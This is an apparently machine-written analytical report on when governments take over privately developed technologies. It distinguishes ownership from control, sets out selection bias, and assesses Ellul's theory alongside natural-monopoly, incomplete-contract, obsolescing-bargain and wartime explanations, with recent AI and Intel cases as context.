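# Whether and when governments take over privately developed transformative technologies

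## What counts as a government takeover

Governments sometimes take over technologies that private firms have built. The British state bought out the country's telegraph companies in 1870, and the US government ran the country's telephones for a year from the summer of 1918. Other technologies, such as microprocessors and search engines, spread just as widely but stayed in private hands in most countries. Why governments take over some technologies and not others is an old question that AI has made pressing. A handful of companies now build AI systems that armies and intelligence agencies want to use, and early in 2026 one of them, Anthropic, clashed openly with the US Department of War over the terms of military use.

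People disagree about whether governments take over powerful technologies partly because they use the word "nationalisation" for very different things. Some writers think it is already plain that states absorb whatever becomes powerful enough. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty*, an essay from a free-market foundation, holds that the AI industry has real autonomy in ordinary times but loses it once a state decides that the technology is critical to its sovereignty. The best-known cases seem to support this, but they are a biased sample, since government intervention is part of the reason they are well known.

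### Ownership and control

*Soft Nationalization*, an essay on US policy towards AI companies, explains that nationalisation traditionally means bringing private assets under state ownership. The term is now used much more loosely. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary from the US think tank R Street, applies the phrase "AI nationalization" to review procedures, licensing and compliance mandates. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation usually starts with measures such as equity stakes, subsidies and export controls, and rarely with a seizure.

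The word "takeover" conflates who owns a technology with who decides how it is used. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, makes the same criticism and instead asks who has custody of an AI system, who may release it, and who makes the final decision when the company and the government disagree.

Ownership and control of a firm can be separate in practice. Bortolotti and Faccio (2008), in *Government Control of Privatized Firms*, studied firms that governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had sold to private investors. At the end of 2000, after the largest wave of privatisation in history, governments still controlled 62.4% of these firms. In some countries, they had kept large shareholdings. In common law countries, they typically relied on golden shares, which give the holder special rights, such as a veto over a merger,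 that are disproportionate to the money invested.

The main forms of state power over a private technology sort as follows.

| Form | What the state does | Who owns | Who runs it | Takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalisation | Acquires the firm or its assets, with or without payment | The state | The state or its appointees | Yes |
| Operating control | Runs the assets while private owners keep legal title | Private owners | The state | Yes |
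| Compulsory order | Commands a firm to supply, prioritise or withhold something | Private owners | The firm, except on the matter ordered | No |
| Licensing | Lets a firm act only with prior permission | Private owners | The firm, within its licence | No |
| Equity stake | Holds shares in the firm | The state and others | Depends on the size and rights of the stake | Only if the stake brings control |
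| Dependence on the state as buyer | Buys much of what the firm sells | Private owners | The firm, under pressure from its customer | No |

In the last column and the rest of this report, a takeover means that a government comes to own a privately developed technology or to direct how it is run. Rules that bind a firm but leave it to run itself do not count.

A compulsory government order can be severe without amounting to a takeover. In June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models. The Spectator's *America's Anthropic blackout won't make the world safer* recounts that the company could not tell foreigners from Americans, so both models became unavailable to everyone. Anthropic still owned the models and decided what to build next.

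Buying power gives a government a subtler form of control. Paying for a technology does not entitle a government to use it however it likes. The newsletter Hyperdimensional pointed out in March 2026 that military contracts routinely restrict use, for instance by barring a communications system from certain countries or certifying an aircraft only for certain conditions. A supplier with many other customers can hold to such terms, but one that depends on a single ministry for its revenue may not be able to afford to, even if it is formally free to refuse the ministry's demands.

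Equity stakes have to be judged case by case, by their size and the rights attached to them. After 2008 the US government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors for a stake of roughly 60%, which it later sold at a loss of about $10 billion, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). A holder of 60% of the votes can normally choose the directors, so a stake of that size counts as ownership even if the state rarely uses its votes, while a stake of a few per cent with no special rights does not.

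Compilers of national statistics routinely have to decide how much government direction amounts to control, because they must put every corporation in either the public or the private sector. An International Monetary Fund paper quotes the test in the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for economic statistics, under which a government controls a corporation if it can determine its general corporate policy, by appointing directors if necessary. This test is workable for technologies too. A firm that received an order about one product would still set its own general policy. But a series of orders that settled what the firm made, for whom and at what price would meet the test, whatever each order was called. Soft nationalisation, meaning growing state direction of firms that remain privately owned, could therefore end in a takeover without any single act of seizure.

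If licensing or close supervision counted as a takeover, governments would have taken over nearly every important technology, including aircraft, medicines, cars, banks and radio. That would leave no group of technologies without a takeover for comparison. Counting only transfers of ownership would be too narrow, because it would exclude episodes in which officials ran an entire industry while shareholders kept their shares. The definition used here avoids both problems, but it requires some difficult judgments about when influence becomes direction.

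### Three cases under three definitions

In July 1918 the US President took "possession" and "control" of every telephone system in the country, but the companies kept their managers and could go on paying dividends (President of the United States, 1918). Britain's private inland telegraphs passed to the Post Office in January 1870 under the *Telegraph Act 1868* (Grace's Guide, *Postal Telegraphs*). In August 2025 the US chipmaker Intel agreed to give the federal government a 9.9% stake with no seat on the board.

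| Case | Only ownership counts | Ownership or direction counts | Any supervision or stake counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US telephones, 1918 | No takeover | Takeover | Takeover |
| British telegraphs, 1870 | Takeover | Takeover | Takeover |
| Intel shares, 2025 | No takeover | No takeover | Takeover |

The number of takeovers rises from one to two to three across the columns, although the facts are the same. Someone could use the right-hand column to argue that states always absorb important technologies, or the left-hand column to argue that they rarely do.

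The same thing has happened in official figures. Thousands of homes owned by English housing associations, the private bodies that provide much of the country's social housing, moved into the public sector and back out without being sold. A 2008 Act gave the government significant powers over the associations. In October 2015 ONS, the UK statistics office, concluded that those powers made them public corporations, and backdated the change to July 2008. Parallel Parliament's *Monday 2nd November 2015* (2015) reproduces a statement in which the minister responsible, Greg Clark, assured Parliament that the decision was purely statistical and "does not nationalise housing associations". The government then cut back local councils' rights to nominate board members and to vote, and ONS moved the associations back into the private sector from November 2017. OBR's *Housing associations classification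 changes and fiscal risks*, a note by the UK's budget watchdog, observes that ministers were unusually candid about giving up just enough control to get that result.

A government can take over a firm without taking over the technology it makes. If it buys one chipmaker among several, for example, it has not taken over chipmaking. Even buying every existing firm may not be enough, because new ones can start up. For this reason, Britain passed a second law, the Telegraph Act of 1869, which gave the Postmaster General the exclusive right to transmit most inland telegrams (GBPS's *Act 32 and 33 Victoria cap 73* reproduces the text).

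### "Privately developed" and "transformative"

Few large technologies are developed entirely with private money. States often pay for early research, when no investor can see a return, and firms pay for the much larger job of turning the results into products. States and firms may go on sharing the cost after that. Intel reported in 2025 that it had invested $108 billion in plant and other capital and $79 billion in research over five years. It had so far received $2.2 billion in grants under the CHIPS Act, a US law that subsidises chip factories, equal to a little over 1% of its investment. On those figures, Intel's technology is overwhelmingly, though not entirely, private, but the figures leave out any public research from decades earlier that it built on.

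Public funding does not determine who owns the resulting technology. Hyperdimensional notes that US defence contracts may let a contractor own and resell know-how it developed with public funds. "Privately developed" is best treated as a matter of degree, based on how far private firms own the working assets and have paid to build them by the time the state steps in. If a government has owned a technology from the beginning, it has nothing to take over, and the question is why it later let private firms in.

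A transformative technology is one that changes how a large part of an economy, or of warfare, works, so that many other activities come to rely on it. Whether a technology qualifies has to be judged by those effects. If it counts as transformative only once a government has treated it as critical, the claim that governments take over critical technologies is true by definition. The ECAEF essay comes close to this circularity because it dates the end of a company's autonomy from the state's decision that the technology is critical.

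### Selection bias

Selection bias arises when researchers choose cases in a way that is related to the outcome they want to explain. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, gives an example from research on economic development. Scholars who wanted to know why some poor countries had grown quickly tended to study Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had kept organised labour weak, so the scholars concluded that repressing labour helped growth.

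Geddes, a political scientist, checked this against a wider set of developing countries. She scored each from 1, where unions were free and strikes legal, to 4, where unions were banned or wholly state-run or violence against workers was severe, and compared the scores with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. Among the East Asian countries alone, repression and growth rose together, with an r-squared of 0.56, meaning that repression statistically accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. When she added slow-growing countries from the rest of the developing world, the r-squared dropped to 0.07 and the slope turned slightly negative, because governments in slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often. Geddes added that so simple a test could not disprove the original idea, since a relationship might reappear once other influences were held constant.

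Studying only technologies that governments took over could make military value look like a cause of takeovers, just as studying only fast-growing countries could make repression look like a cause of growth. Telegraphs, telephones and nuclear reactors all mattered to armed forces, and governments took charge of all three somewhere, but we learn little from this until we know how many technologies of equal military value stayed in private hands. A researcher who chose the East Asian countries by region rather than by growth would still have gone wrong, because growth in the region was unusually high. A collection of wartime cases may mislead in the same way if governments seize more of everything in wartime.

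Cases without a takeover are most useful when the suspected cause of takeovers was present. Geddes credits the sociologist Theda Skocpol with making this kind of comparison. Skocpol explained the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions partly by military threats from abroad, and she also examined Prussia and Japan, which faced threats at least as severe as France's but had no revolution. Likewise, if a technology stayed private even though generals badly wanted it and their country felt in danger, that is a serious problem for the view that states always take what they need. A private technology that no general ever wanted doesn't test that view.

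Sorting cases this way requires a settled definition of the outcome. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, argues that debates about this bias are hindered by misunderstandings over the dependent variable, the outcome to be explained. For example, US telephones in 1918 are a clear case of a takeover if government control is enough, but not if only ownership counts.

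### What each kind of evidence can show

Theories explain why certain conditions, such as military need or the cost of duplicating a network, might push a technology towards state control, but they cannot establish that these conditions ever had that effect or that the effect was strong enough to matter.

Cross-country statistics can help estimate how often a condition and a takeover occur together, because they can include countries where no takeover happened. But any weaknesses in how the cases were coded carry over into the estimates. For example, a researcher would have recorded British housing associations in 2010 as private if using the official figures available in 2014, but as public if using those available in late 2016. Legal title is also far easier to code than day-to-day direction, so large data sets tend to capture ownership and miss operating control.

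Case histories are better for establishing sequence and motive. They can show whether the supposed cause came before the takeover, what officials said they wanted, and who resisted. For example, BT's *Private telegraph companies* records that Britain's largest telegraph company opposed nationalisation, which no table of ownership dates would include. But a single history can't show how often takeovers happen.

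Statutes, proclamations and court rulings define powers precisely. The 1918 proclamation set the hour at which control passed to the government, allowed the government to return any system to its owners, and was based on a resolution of Congress that required just compensation. But it does not show how the powers worked in practice, because it would have allowed the Postmaster General to overrule the telephone companies every day or leave them almost entirely alone.

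Current events are the hardest to classify, because the participants control most of the record. Intel announced its 2025 deal as a "historic agreement". Fifteen months later, *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) described court papers in which a Commerce Department lawyer had warned the company against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Intel's lawyers maintain that the board did negotiate and won better terms, and a judge was due to hear the case on 10 December 2026. Anyone who coded the deal as freely agreed in 2025 would now have to mark it as disputed.

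Forecasts are useful evidence of what informed people expect and why, but a forecast cannot support the theory that produced it. The Cairo Review predicts that the leading US AI companies will stay privately owned but come to resemble defence contractors, and it lists developments that could lead the US government to take more control, such as military dependence on the models. A forecast like this can at least be tested, because its reasoning would be wrong if the armed forces came to depend on the models and the government still did not take more control.

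## Ellul's theory that large techniques pass to the state

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a French sociologist and historian of law, argued in *The Technological Society* (1954, English translation 1964) that a method stops being purely private once it can act on masses of people, and that governments then absorb it whatever their political beliefs. Other theories of why governments take over technologies give more weight to monopoly, contracts or war, but Ellul's comes closest to a general law.

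Ellul uses "technique" to mean any method people choose for its efficiency. Turbines, double-entry bookkeeping, advertising and ways of teaching children to read are all techniques in this sense. His examples of state takeovers therefore include schools, hospitals and insurance companies.

Ellul could observe many takeovers in France, which nationalised the carmaker Renault, most of its electricity and gas companies, and its largest banks and insurers in 1945 and 1946. Generalising from that time and place risks the selection bias that Geddes found in studies of fast-growing economies, because nearly all the most readily available cases had the same outcome.

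### Why techniques leave private hands

According to Ellul, states had few techniques beyond soldiering, taxation and the courts until about 1800. They could hardly enforce orders at a distance, since one sent from Paris took at least eight days to reach Marseille. Meanwhile, churches, merchants and others outside the state developed better ways to teach, transport goods and care for the poor. Ellul gives three reasons why states later moved into these fields.

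The first is the technique's reach. When a few masters taught on a bridge in Paris, only a handful of students heard them, and rulers had no need to care. Universities were much larger, and by the eighteenth century churchmen such as Jean-Baptiste de la Salle hoped to make schooling free and compulsory for every child. A private body with that much influence was doing what rulers regarded as their own business. Ellul applies the same reasoning to modern techniques, calling it "unthinkable" to leave atomic energy in private hands or to let a private citizen use radio to stir up agitation across the world. He also cites a 1949 report to the US Congress, according to which atomic research and production must stay in the public domain.

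In the same passage, Ellul concedes that the state is not the only possible owner. Where people did not appeal to the state, he writes, they had to set up organisations "as vast and powerful as the state itself", meaning trusts and corporations, to exploit these techniques.

His second reason is cost. According to Ellul, an hour's flight in a B-17 bomber cost 60,000 francs in 1944, while an hour in its replacement, the B-36, cost 400,000 in 1950. The price of the aircraft rose from 120 million francs to 1.6 billion, and the prototype of the later B-52 cost 40 billion. A steel plant producing a million tons a year needed an initial investment of 125 billion francs. Ellul concludes that no private fortune can meet such costs, and that even airlines can no longer afford the latest equipment.

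These figures are weaker evidence than they look. French prices rose several times over between 1944 and 1950, and Ellul does not say whether he allowed for this. Governments are also the only customers for heavy bombers, so they would have paid for bombers even if the price had stayed low. The steel plant is a better example, but Ellul gives its cost without saying how much private investors could raise.

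High costs lead to state control in two steps. Ellul assumes that the public would not tolerate slower technical progress, so governments have to make up what private firms cannot pay. Governments then want something in return. A state that pays for a polar expedition, for example, will expect scientific results or mineral rights, not sport or honours.

Ellul thinks some tasks also require more authority than any private firm has. His main example is electricity. Separate local networks are wasteful and make it hard to route the lines, so engineers want to connect them. Ellul finds it "immediately clear" that only the state can do this. He does not explain why the companies could not connect their networks by agreement.

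The third reason is that governments came to see themselves as the organisers of national life. Ellul holds that older communities had broken down and individuals could no longer manage their own affairs alone, so people of all political views asked the state for more justice and equality. When a government took charge of schooling, it inherited an organisation and a method of teaching. It then developed these further, and so became more involved in education.

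### How the state absorbs a technique

Ellul thought private individuals were far better inventors than the state, because they care more about the result, face competitors and have little money to waste. In his view, governments have so much money and power that their officials seldom look for the cheapest way to do anything. He pointed out that private banks began to mechanise their office work in 1914 and German industry in 1926, while public administration followed only around 1940.

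Private inventors, however, each work on a narrow problem for profit, and nobody fits the results together. Ellul believes that only the state can coordinate railways with road traffic, or steel production with the making of vehicles and aircraft. In his account, private people therefore create a technique and bring it to a high standard, and the state takes it over once it matters to everyone.

Ellul expects a technique to work in much the same way after the state takes it over. A nationalised insurance company keeps its actuarial methods, and a nationalised car factory runs its assembly line at the same speed. His longest example is the French Revolution, whose leaders tried to replace church schools and charities with systems of their own design. These failed, and later governments brought back the old teaching methods and hospitals, and even the monks and nuns who had done the work, but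 kept all of it under state control.

He tells a similar story about Nazi Germany. The party had promised to sweep away capitalist finance, yet by 1938 Hjalmar Schacht, who ran the central bank, was insisting that only orthodox methods could fund the regime. Ellul concludes that at any given time there are only a few efficient ways to get a particular result, and that governments which ignore them fail.

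Ellul therefore thinks arguments about nationalisation miss the point. If efficiency determines how a factory must run, a socialist government that acquires it will run it much as its capitalist owners did, and the result will be state capitalism. Doctrine also has little to do with the decision to acquire it. In Ellul's view, the main threat to private enterprise is technical progress, which pushes liberal and socialist governments into the same fields.

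In *The Technological System*, a sequel first published in French in 1977, Ellul (1980) uses a case from Peru to argue that technical need can override ideology. In 1968 the Peruvian government asked Soviet experts how to mine a rich but difficult copper deposit at Cuajone. The experts replied that only the United States had the necessary technology and advised Peru to give the work to the Americans. By early 1970 Peru had expropriated a foreign oil company, and its government was unsure what to do about the copper contract. The case supports that claim, but it also counts against Ellul's claim that techniques pass to the state, because a government that cannot operate a technique by itself has a strong reason to leave it with the private firm that can.

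### Five predictions

Ellul often writes as though technique itself made demands and imposed decisions. His theory is easier to test when restated as predictions about what governments and investors will do. He never listed such predictions, but his argument implies at least these five.

| What Ellul's argument implies | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Once a technique can reach a whole population, the state comes to own or direct it | Techniques with mass reach stay private for decades, even under strong governments |
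| As the leading equipment becomes more expensive, private owners drop out | Private investors go on paying for the most expensive equipment |
| When separate networks join up, the state runs the combined network | Private companies connect their networks and keep running them |
| Governments with opposed doctrines take over the same techniques | Takeovers follow changes of government or doctrine, with no change in the technology |
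| A technique works in much the same way after a takeover | Methods change markedly when ownership changes |

Ellul made one forecast about farming that is specific enough to check. Threshers, reapers and crop-spraying aircraft were too expensive for the average French farmer. Ellul considered leasing firms and farmers' co-operatives, but thought both would hesitate to buy machines that stood idle for most of the year. That left large capitalist estates or state collective farms, and he judged that the balance would "almost certainly" swing towards the collectives.

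Contrary to Ellul's theory, farmers in western Europe and North America mechanised thoroughly on private land, and China broke up its collective farms from the late 1970s. Ellul was right that farm machines would spread and that many farmers could not pay for them outright, but he underestimated how many ways private people have of sharing or financing an expensive machine.

He also expected that using atomic energy would lead to state control of all energy sources. The United States has had nuclear power stations since the 1950s, but private companies still produce nearly all its oil, gas and coal.

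### Can the theory be refuted?

Ellul might not have accepted either failure as evidence against his theory, because he left himself several ways to explain such cases. The most important is his loose idea of control. He writes that radio in every country is "at least under the supervision of the state", even where private companies own it. By that standard, a licensed commercial station confirms the theory as well as a state monopoly does, so almost no outcome could count against it.

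Ellul's theory becomes testable if supervision does not count as a takeover, because many licensed private broadcasters that chose their own programmes would then be evidence against it. A defender could reply that Ellul was describing a general growth of state power, for which licences are good evidence. That reading is reasonable, but it makes the theory a claim about regulation, which cannot explain why Britain bought its telegraphs while other governments only licensed theirs.

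Ellul also discounted cases that did not fit his theory. He compared artisans, small traders and small farmers to residues of the past, which still existed but had no future, and said that he had considered only "moving forces". He set no date by which the residues should disappear, so an industry that remains private can always be explained as one that the state has not reached yet.

This conflicts with the standards of evidence Ellul himself later adopted. In the sequel, he cites with approval the principle that a statement is not scientific if no conceivable evidence could contradict it. He also warns that anyone who believes they have found the decisive factor in society will be tempted to ignore contrary facts.

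Ellul's concession about corporations weakens his theory more than its vagueness does. He says elsewhere in *The Technological Society* that the concentration of capital leads either to an economy of corporations or to a state economy. His argument about scale predicts that large techniques will end up with large organisations, but not whether those will be corporations or states. The difference mattered little to him, since he thought very large firms and states obey the same technical rules. He compared Standard Oil's international policy to that of a state. But anyone who wants to know when governments take over private technologies needs to know why a technique would pass to the state rather than to a giant corporation.

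Ellul treats the atomic research laboratories as part of the growth of the state, but does not ask how much the companies that ran them decided. The US government owned the laboratories and supplied the raw materials, while Union Carbide operated Oak Ridge and General Electric operated Hanford. This was the reverse of the arrangement for US telephones in 1918, when the government controlled networks that private companies owned.

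Ellul's argument from cost is also incomplete. Rising costs push out private owners only if they rise faster than the money private investors can raise, and Ellul measured only the costs. He assumed that private capital had reached its limit, but the scale of Intel's largely private investment suggests that the limit was much further off. Even where private money does run out, the state can subsidize a firm without running it. Ellul is right that governments attach conditions to their money, but those conditions can range from requiring an annual report to taking full control.

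Finally, his third reason is hard to reconcile with his dismissal of ideology. If governments take on new tasks partly because citizens and parties demand justice and equality, then political beliefs help cause takeovers. Ellul could answer that technical change produced those demands by breaking up older communities, but he would then need to explain why countries with similar technology have often made different choices about ownership.

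### Elwell's reading

The sociologist Frank Elwell, who is broadly sympathetic to Ellul, restates the theory in a milder form. In *Technique and the State*, a chapter of his book *Technique and Control*, Elwell (2026) writes that, for Ellul, nuclear energy, electrical grids and communications require "state ownership or at least strong regulatory oversight." Elwell also allows that ideology affects how quickly governments expand into a field, though he agrees with Ellul that it is not the root cause.

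Elwell says Ellul was wrong about private media and could not imagine private communication empires like the one Rupert Murdoch later built. Elwell links the growth of such empires to the end of the Fairness Doctrine, a US rule that required broadcasters to present contrasting views on public issues. But he says Ellul was right about the danger, since weak oversight has allowed private networks to agitate against the state.

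This defends the theory less well than Elwell suggests. Ellul claimed that states would not leave such power in private hands, but the US government relaxed its control over broadcasters while their reach was still growing. Evidently, a government can see private owners gain the power to turn the public against it and still decide not to take that power away.

Research spending is another test of the argument from cost. Elwell reports that US federal spending on research and development rose from $3.5 billion in 1955 to $138.9 billion in 2019, before adjusting for inflation. But business spending rose faster, and by 2019 it made up 70.7% of the national total. Elwell considers this share misleading because the public indirectly pays for part of it through tax credits. That is a fair point about cost, but a company that claims a tax credit still chooses its own projects.

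Ellul also thought that profits often stagnated or fell as firms grew, which would have made it harder for large firms to pay for expensive techniques. But in another chapter, *Technique and the Economy*, Elwell cites a 2019 study by Gustavo Grullon and colleagues, which found that U.S. industries had become more concentrated since the late 1990s and that profit margins were higher in the most concentrated ones. In his chapter on Ellul's sequel, also called *The Technological System*, Elwell observes that corporations have gained wealth and political power relative to governments. If so, the corporate alternative that Ellul mentioned in passing has become more likely since he wrote.

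Elwell's other main correction is that public resistance can restrain technique. Ellul wrote in *The Technological Society* that nothing in society could do so any longer, but Elwell notes that Ellul began to reconsider after the student revolts of 1968. Elwell argues that environmental, anti-nuclear and other movements have since blocked or changed many technical projects. Such movements could push a government towards or away from a takeover, which makes the outcome harder to predict from the technology alone.

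### Computers and the state in Ellul's later work

By the 1970s Ellul had computers to consider. As Elwell points out, they had begun with military money and then spread to private organisations, the opposite of the path Ellul had described for techniques in general. The sequel discusses what governments will do with computers but does not predict a government takeover of the computer industry.

Ellul sides with the experts who expected computers to concentrate power in whoever controlled the data, against others who thought open data banks would let everyone take part in political decisions. He accepts that computers might have spread power more widely in a society without existing institutions, but they arrived in states that were already centralising, and he expected them to speed this up. A government could use them to combine separate files into a single record of each person's offences,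 medical operations and bank transactions.

Ellul thought privacy laws would stop private individuals from prying into one another's lives, but that the state would ignore the laws whenever it felt threatened. This prediction is about access to information, and it could come true without any takeover, because a government can obtain a company's records without owning its computers.

In the sequel, Ellul also rejects nationalisation as a cure for the harm technology does. He lists writers, including the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who he says wanted the state to take charge of technical progress, and accuses them of imagining a wise and selfless state that has never existed. Real governments seek power and depend on technical experts, so he expected them to push technology further in the same direction and make society more oppressive. He thought a takeover would change who controlled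 the technology without making that control democratic.

In discussing data banks, however, Ellul says that the group running them would have a decisive advantage and could challenge a government's economic plan using millions of facts that nobody else had. He does not say that this group must be part of the state. A private company in that position would know more than the government supposed to supervise it, and Ellul does not consider whether the government would then seize the company, buy its services or come to depend on it.

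## Other theories: monopoly, contracts, war and political limits

Ellul did not settle why a very large technology would pass to the state rather than to a very large company. Other writers disagree about the reason. Their explanations include economic crises, the cost of duplicating a network, gaps in contracts, investments that owners cannot move, and war.

### Engels and the limits of the company

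Friedrich Engels reached a similar conclusion three-quarters of a century before Ellul, in *Anti-Dühring* (1878). He argued that competition forces manufacturers to keep improving their machinery, so output grows faster than markets and causes a general crisis about every ten years. He counted five since 1825 and thought he was living through the sixth. In his account, each crisis ruins many firms and concentrates capital in joint-stock companies. Eventually even these prove inadequate, and the state "will ultimately have to" direct production. Engels expected this need to arise first in the post, the telegraphs and the railways.

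Unlike Ellul, Engels gave reasons for thinking that giant companies would not last. *Socialism: Utopian and Scientific*, a later version of his argument, describes how 48 English alkali works merged into one company in 1890, with a capital of £6 million. Engels thought no nation would put up with such open exploitation. He also argued that salaried employees already did all the real work in large companies, so a state could replace the shareholders without losing any skill.

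The alkali company counts against the theory, because it became part of the chemical group ICI in 1926 and never passed to the state. The main Prussian railway lines did pass to the state, but Engels said in a note that Bismarck, the German chancellor, had taken them over under no economic compulsion. Bismarck wanted the lines ready for war, their employees' votes, and an income that did not depend on parliament. Engels therefore separated takeovers that had become economically inevitable from those that politicians merely found useful, but he gave no way of telling in advance which industries had outgrown private companies.

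### Natural monopoly

In some industries monopoly needs no crisis, because one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than two. Economists call such an industry a natural monopoly. If C(q) is the cost of producing a quantity q, the condition is

C(q₁ + q₂) < C(q₁) + C(q₂)

for any way of dividing the output between two firms.

Suppose a telephone network costs £100 million a year to maintain, however many people use it, and each customer adds £10. One company with two million customers spends £120 million, or £60 per customer. If two companies split those customers equally, each spends £110 million, or £110 per customer.

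Competition is unlikely to last here. Once both companies have laid their wires, each gains from winning a customer at any price above £10, so they undercut each other until neither can pay for its network. Then one fails, or they merge. The survivor can charge far more than £60, because newcomers expect that building a second network would start the same price war.

A government can respond by leaving the network in private hands and capping the price at £60, which just covers the company's costs, or it can buy the network and charge £60 itself. The cost of the wires is the same either way. Some people would pay £30 for a telephone but not £60, even though adding them costs only £10. A state owner could charge them £10 and pay for the network out of taxes. But a government could also pay that subsidy to a private company, so serving these people does not require public ownership.

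Regulators depend on the company to tell them its costs. A company with two million customers that persuades the regulator it needs £75 per customer rather than £60 collects an extra £30 million a year. A ministry that owns the network can partly avoid this problem by inspecting the accounts itself, although the network's managers may then have less reason to keep costs down.

Natural monopoly theory therefore predicts where governments will intervene better than it predicts whether they will regulate or buy. It also predicts that their interest should fade as networks become cheap to duplicate. If new equipment cut the cost of maintaining the network from £100 million to £5 million, one company would spend £12.50 per customer and two competing companies would spend £15. Many governments would accept the extra £2.50 for the sake of competition.

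### What a contract leaves out

Regulators and government buyers have to write down what they want from a private firm. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models what happens when they cannot do so fully. When a contract is incomplete, whoever owns the asset decides the important matters it leaves unspecified.

In the model, a manager runs a facility such as a prison for a government that is its only customer. The manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). The manager can also put effort *i* into innovation, which adds β(i) to quality, net of its costs. The government can see all this but cannot prove it to a court, so the contract cannot cover it.

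A private owner can cut costs without permission and keep all the savings, while the government bears any resulting harm. The owner profits from an innovation only if the government agrees to a higher price, and the model assumes that the two split the gain equally. Under state ownership, the manager needs the government's permission for both cost cuts and innovations, so the manager and government bargain over the combined gain after subtracting the harm. The government can also replace the manager and still use some of the manager's ideas, but it would lose a share λ of the gain, where λ is a number from 0 to 1.

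If B₀ is the value of the basic service, C₀ its cost and P₀ the agreed price or wage, the payoffs are as follows.

| Owner | Government's payoff | Manager's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Private manager | B₀ − P₀ + ½β(i) − b(e) | P₀ − C₀ + ½β(i) + c(e) − e − i |
| State | B₀ − P₀ + (1 − λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] | P₀ − C₀ + (λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i |

The private manager's payoff does not include the harm b(e), so a private manager keeps cutting costs until another pound's worth of effort saves only a pound, whatever this does to quality. A state manager takes the harm into account but gets at most half of any gain, and so puts too little effort into both cost-cutting and innovation. In the model, private ownership is always cheaper, but quality may be better or worse.

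An example with invented numbers shows when each owner does better. Cost-cutting saves 4√e million pounds. Innovation is worth 0.8√i million pounds where it matters little and 8√i million pounds where it matters a lot, and λ is one half. The table gives the total gain to both sides beyond the basic service, after subtracting the manager's effort.

| Hidden harm per £1 saved | Value of innovation | Private ownership | State ownership |
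|---|---|---|---|
| 90p | Low | −£3.1m | £0.1m |
| 90p | High | £8.8m | £7.0m |
| 10p | Low | £3.3m | £1.5m |

In the top row, the private manager spends £4 million worth of effort to save £8 million and destroys £7.2 million of quality. The state manager hardly cuts costs, which is better because cutting them would have gained almost nothing. In the middle row, the harm is just as bad, but private ownership is better because the private manager innovates more.

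Hart and colleagues think prisons resemble the top row. Private prisons in the United States cost perhaps 10% less per prisoner, mostly because they spent less on guards. In a comparison by Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over fifteen months, while two state prisons reported 21 and 51. Different reporting practices may explain some of the gap.

Hart and colleagues favour private production of weapons, because a government can write performance requirements into the contract and innovation matters enormously. This contradicts Ellul, who used bombers to argue that expensive techniques must pass to the state. Hart and colleagues also favour private refuse collection, even though sending rival lorries down the same street would be wasteful, so a natural monopoly can be better in private hands.

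Foreign policy is their clearest case for state provision. Nobody could have written a contract specifying what a privatised State Department should do if Russia renounced communism. The government would have had to buy the contractor's consent whenever it changed policy. By the same reasoning, a government has most to gain from taking over a technology when it cannot specify in advance how it will want the technology used, and when the owner's refusal would be very damaging.

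The model shows what a well-meaning government should do, which is a serious weakness in a forecast. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that real politicians may sell public assets cheaply in return for bribes, or keep too much in state ownership to please public-sector unions. The model also assumes a single customer, which limits where it applies. The case for state ownership is weaker when a company sells mainly to members of the public who can judge quality and go elsewhere, because the company then loses money by cutting quality.

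### Bargains that weaken once the money is sunk

Sometimes a government takes over a firm because the firm can no longer leave. Raymond Vernon, a Harvard scholar of multinational companies, called this the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) explain it in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*. A foreign mining company has the most bargaining power before it invests, because it can still take its money and skills to another country, so the host government offers it good terms. Once the company has built the mine, it cannot move it. Local people learn the business, and large profits sent abroad make the original terms look too generous. The government then raises taxes or adds conditions, and may eventually seize the mine.

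In 1971 Chile nationalised the copper operations of two US companies, Kennecott and Anaconda. Kennecott had built alliances inside Chile and abroad, which did not stop the takeover but helped it obtain nearly full compensation. Anaconda had no allies in the country and received nothing.

A firm's bargaining position is much less likely to weaken when its valuable assets are people and knowledge. A government that seizes a mine still gets the copper, but if it seizes a laboratory, the engineers can resign and the parent company can stop sending new designs. A government that wants future products as well as current ones therefore has a reason to keep the firm willing to cooperate.

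Studies of manufacturing support this. Stephen Kobrin's *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (1987) used data on 563 subsidiaries of US firms in 49 countries. It found that relative bargaining power affected the terms, but that companies' power did not have the inherent decline found in mining. Eden and colleagues also describe a study of foreign carmakers in Mexico, where the government was strongest when the companies first wanted to enter the market. The companies grew stronger later, as local suppliers and distributors came to depend on them. In India between 1973 and 1985, foreign firms with more advanced technology protected their position better over time.

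Many technology firms have both fixed and mobile assets. A chip factory is about as hard to move as a mine, but the people who know how to run it can leave. Vernon's theory implies that governments will take over power stations and cable networks more often than they take over design firms, and usually after local staff have learned to operate them.

Even so, Eden and colleagues report that bargains seldom obsolesced, because companies found ways to protect themselves. The theory also concerns foreign firms dealing with a host government. A domestic firm is within its government's reach from the start, so sinking money into a factory changes less. Vernon did later see more friction between companies and their home governments. In *The realist adjusts the sails*, Eden (2000) reads Vernon's last book (1998) as suggesting that rich countries were demanding more from the multinationals within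 their borders.

### War and the ratchet

In wartime, a government may need a technology too urgently to negotiate with its owner. It also meets less resistance, since people who would normally defend private property may accept emergency powers. On this view, takeovers should cluster during and just before wars and involve technologies with direct military uses. Bismarck's wish to control the railways before a war fits this theory better than Engels's own.

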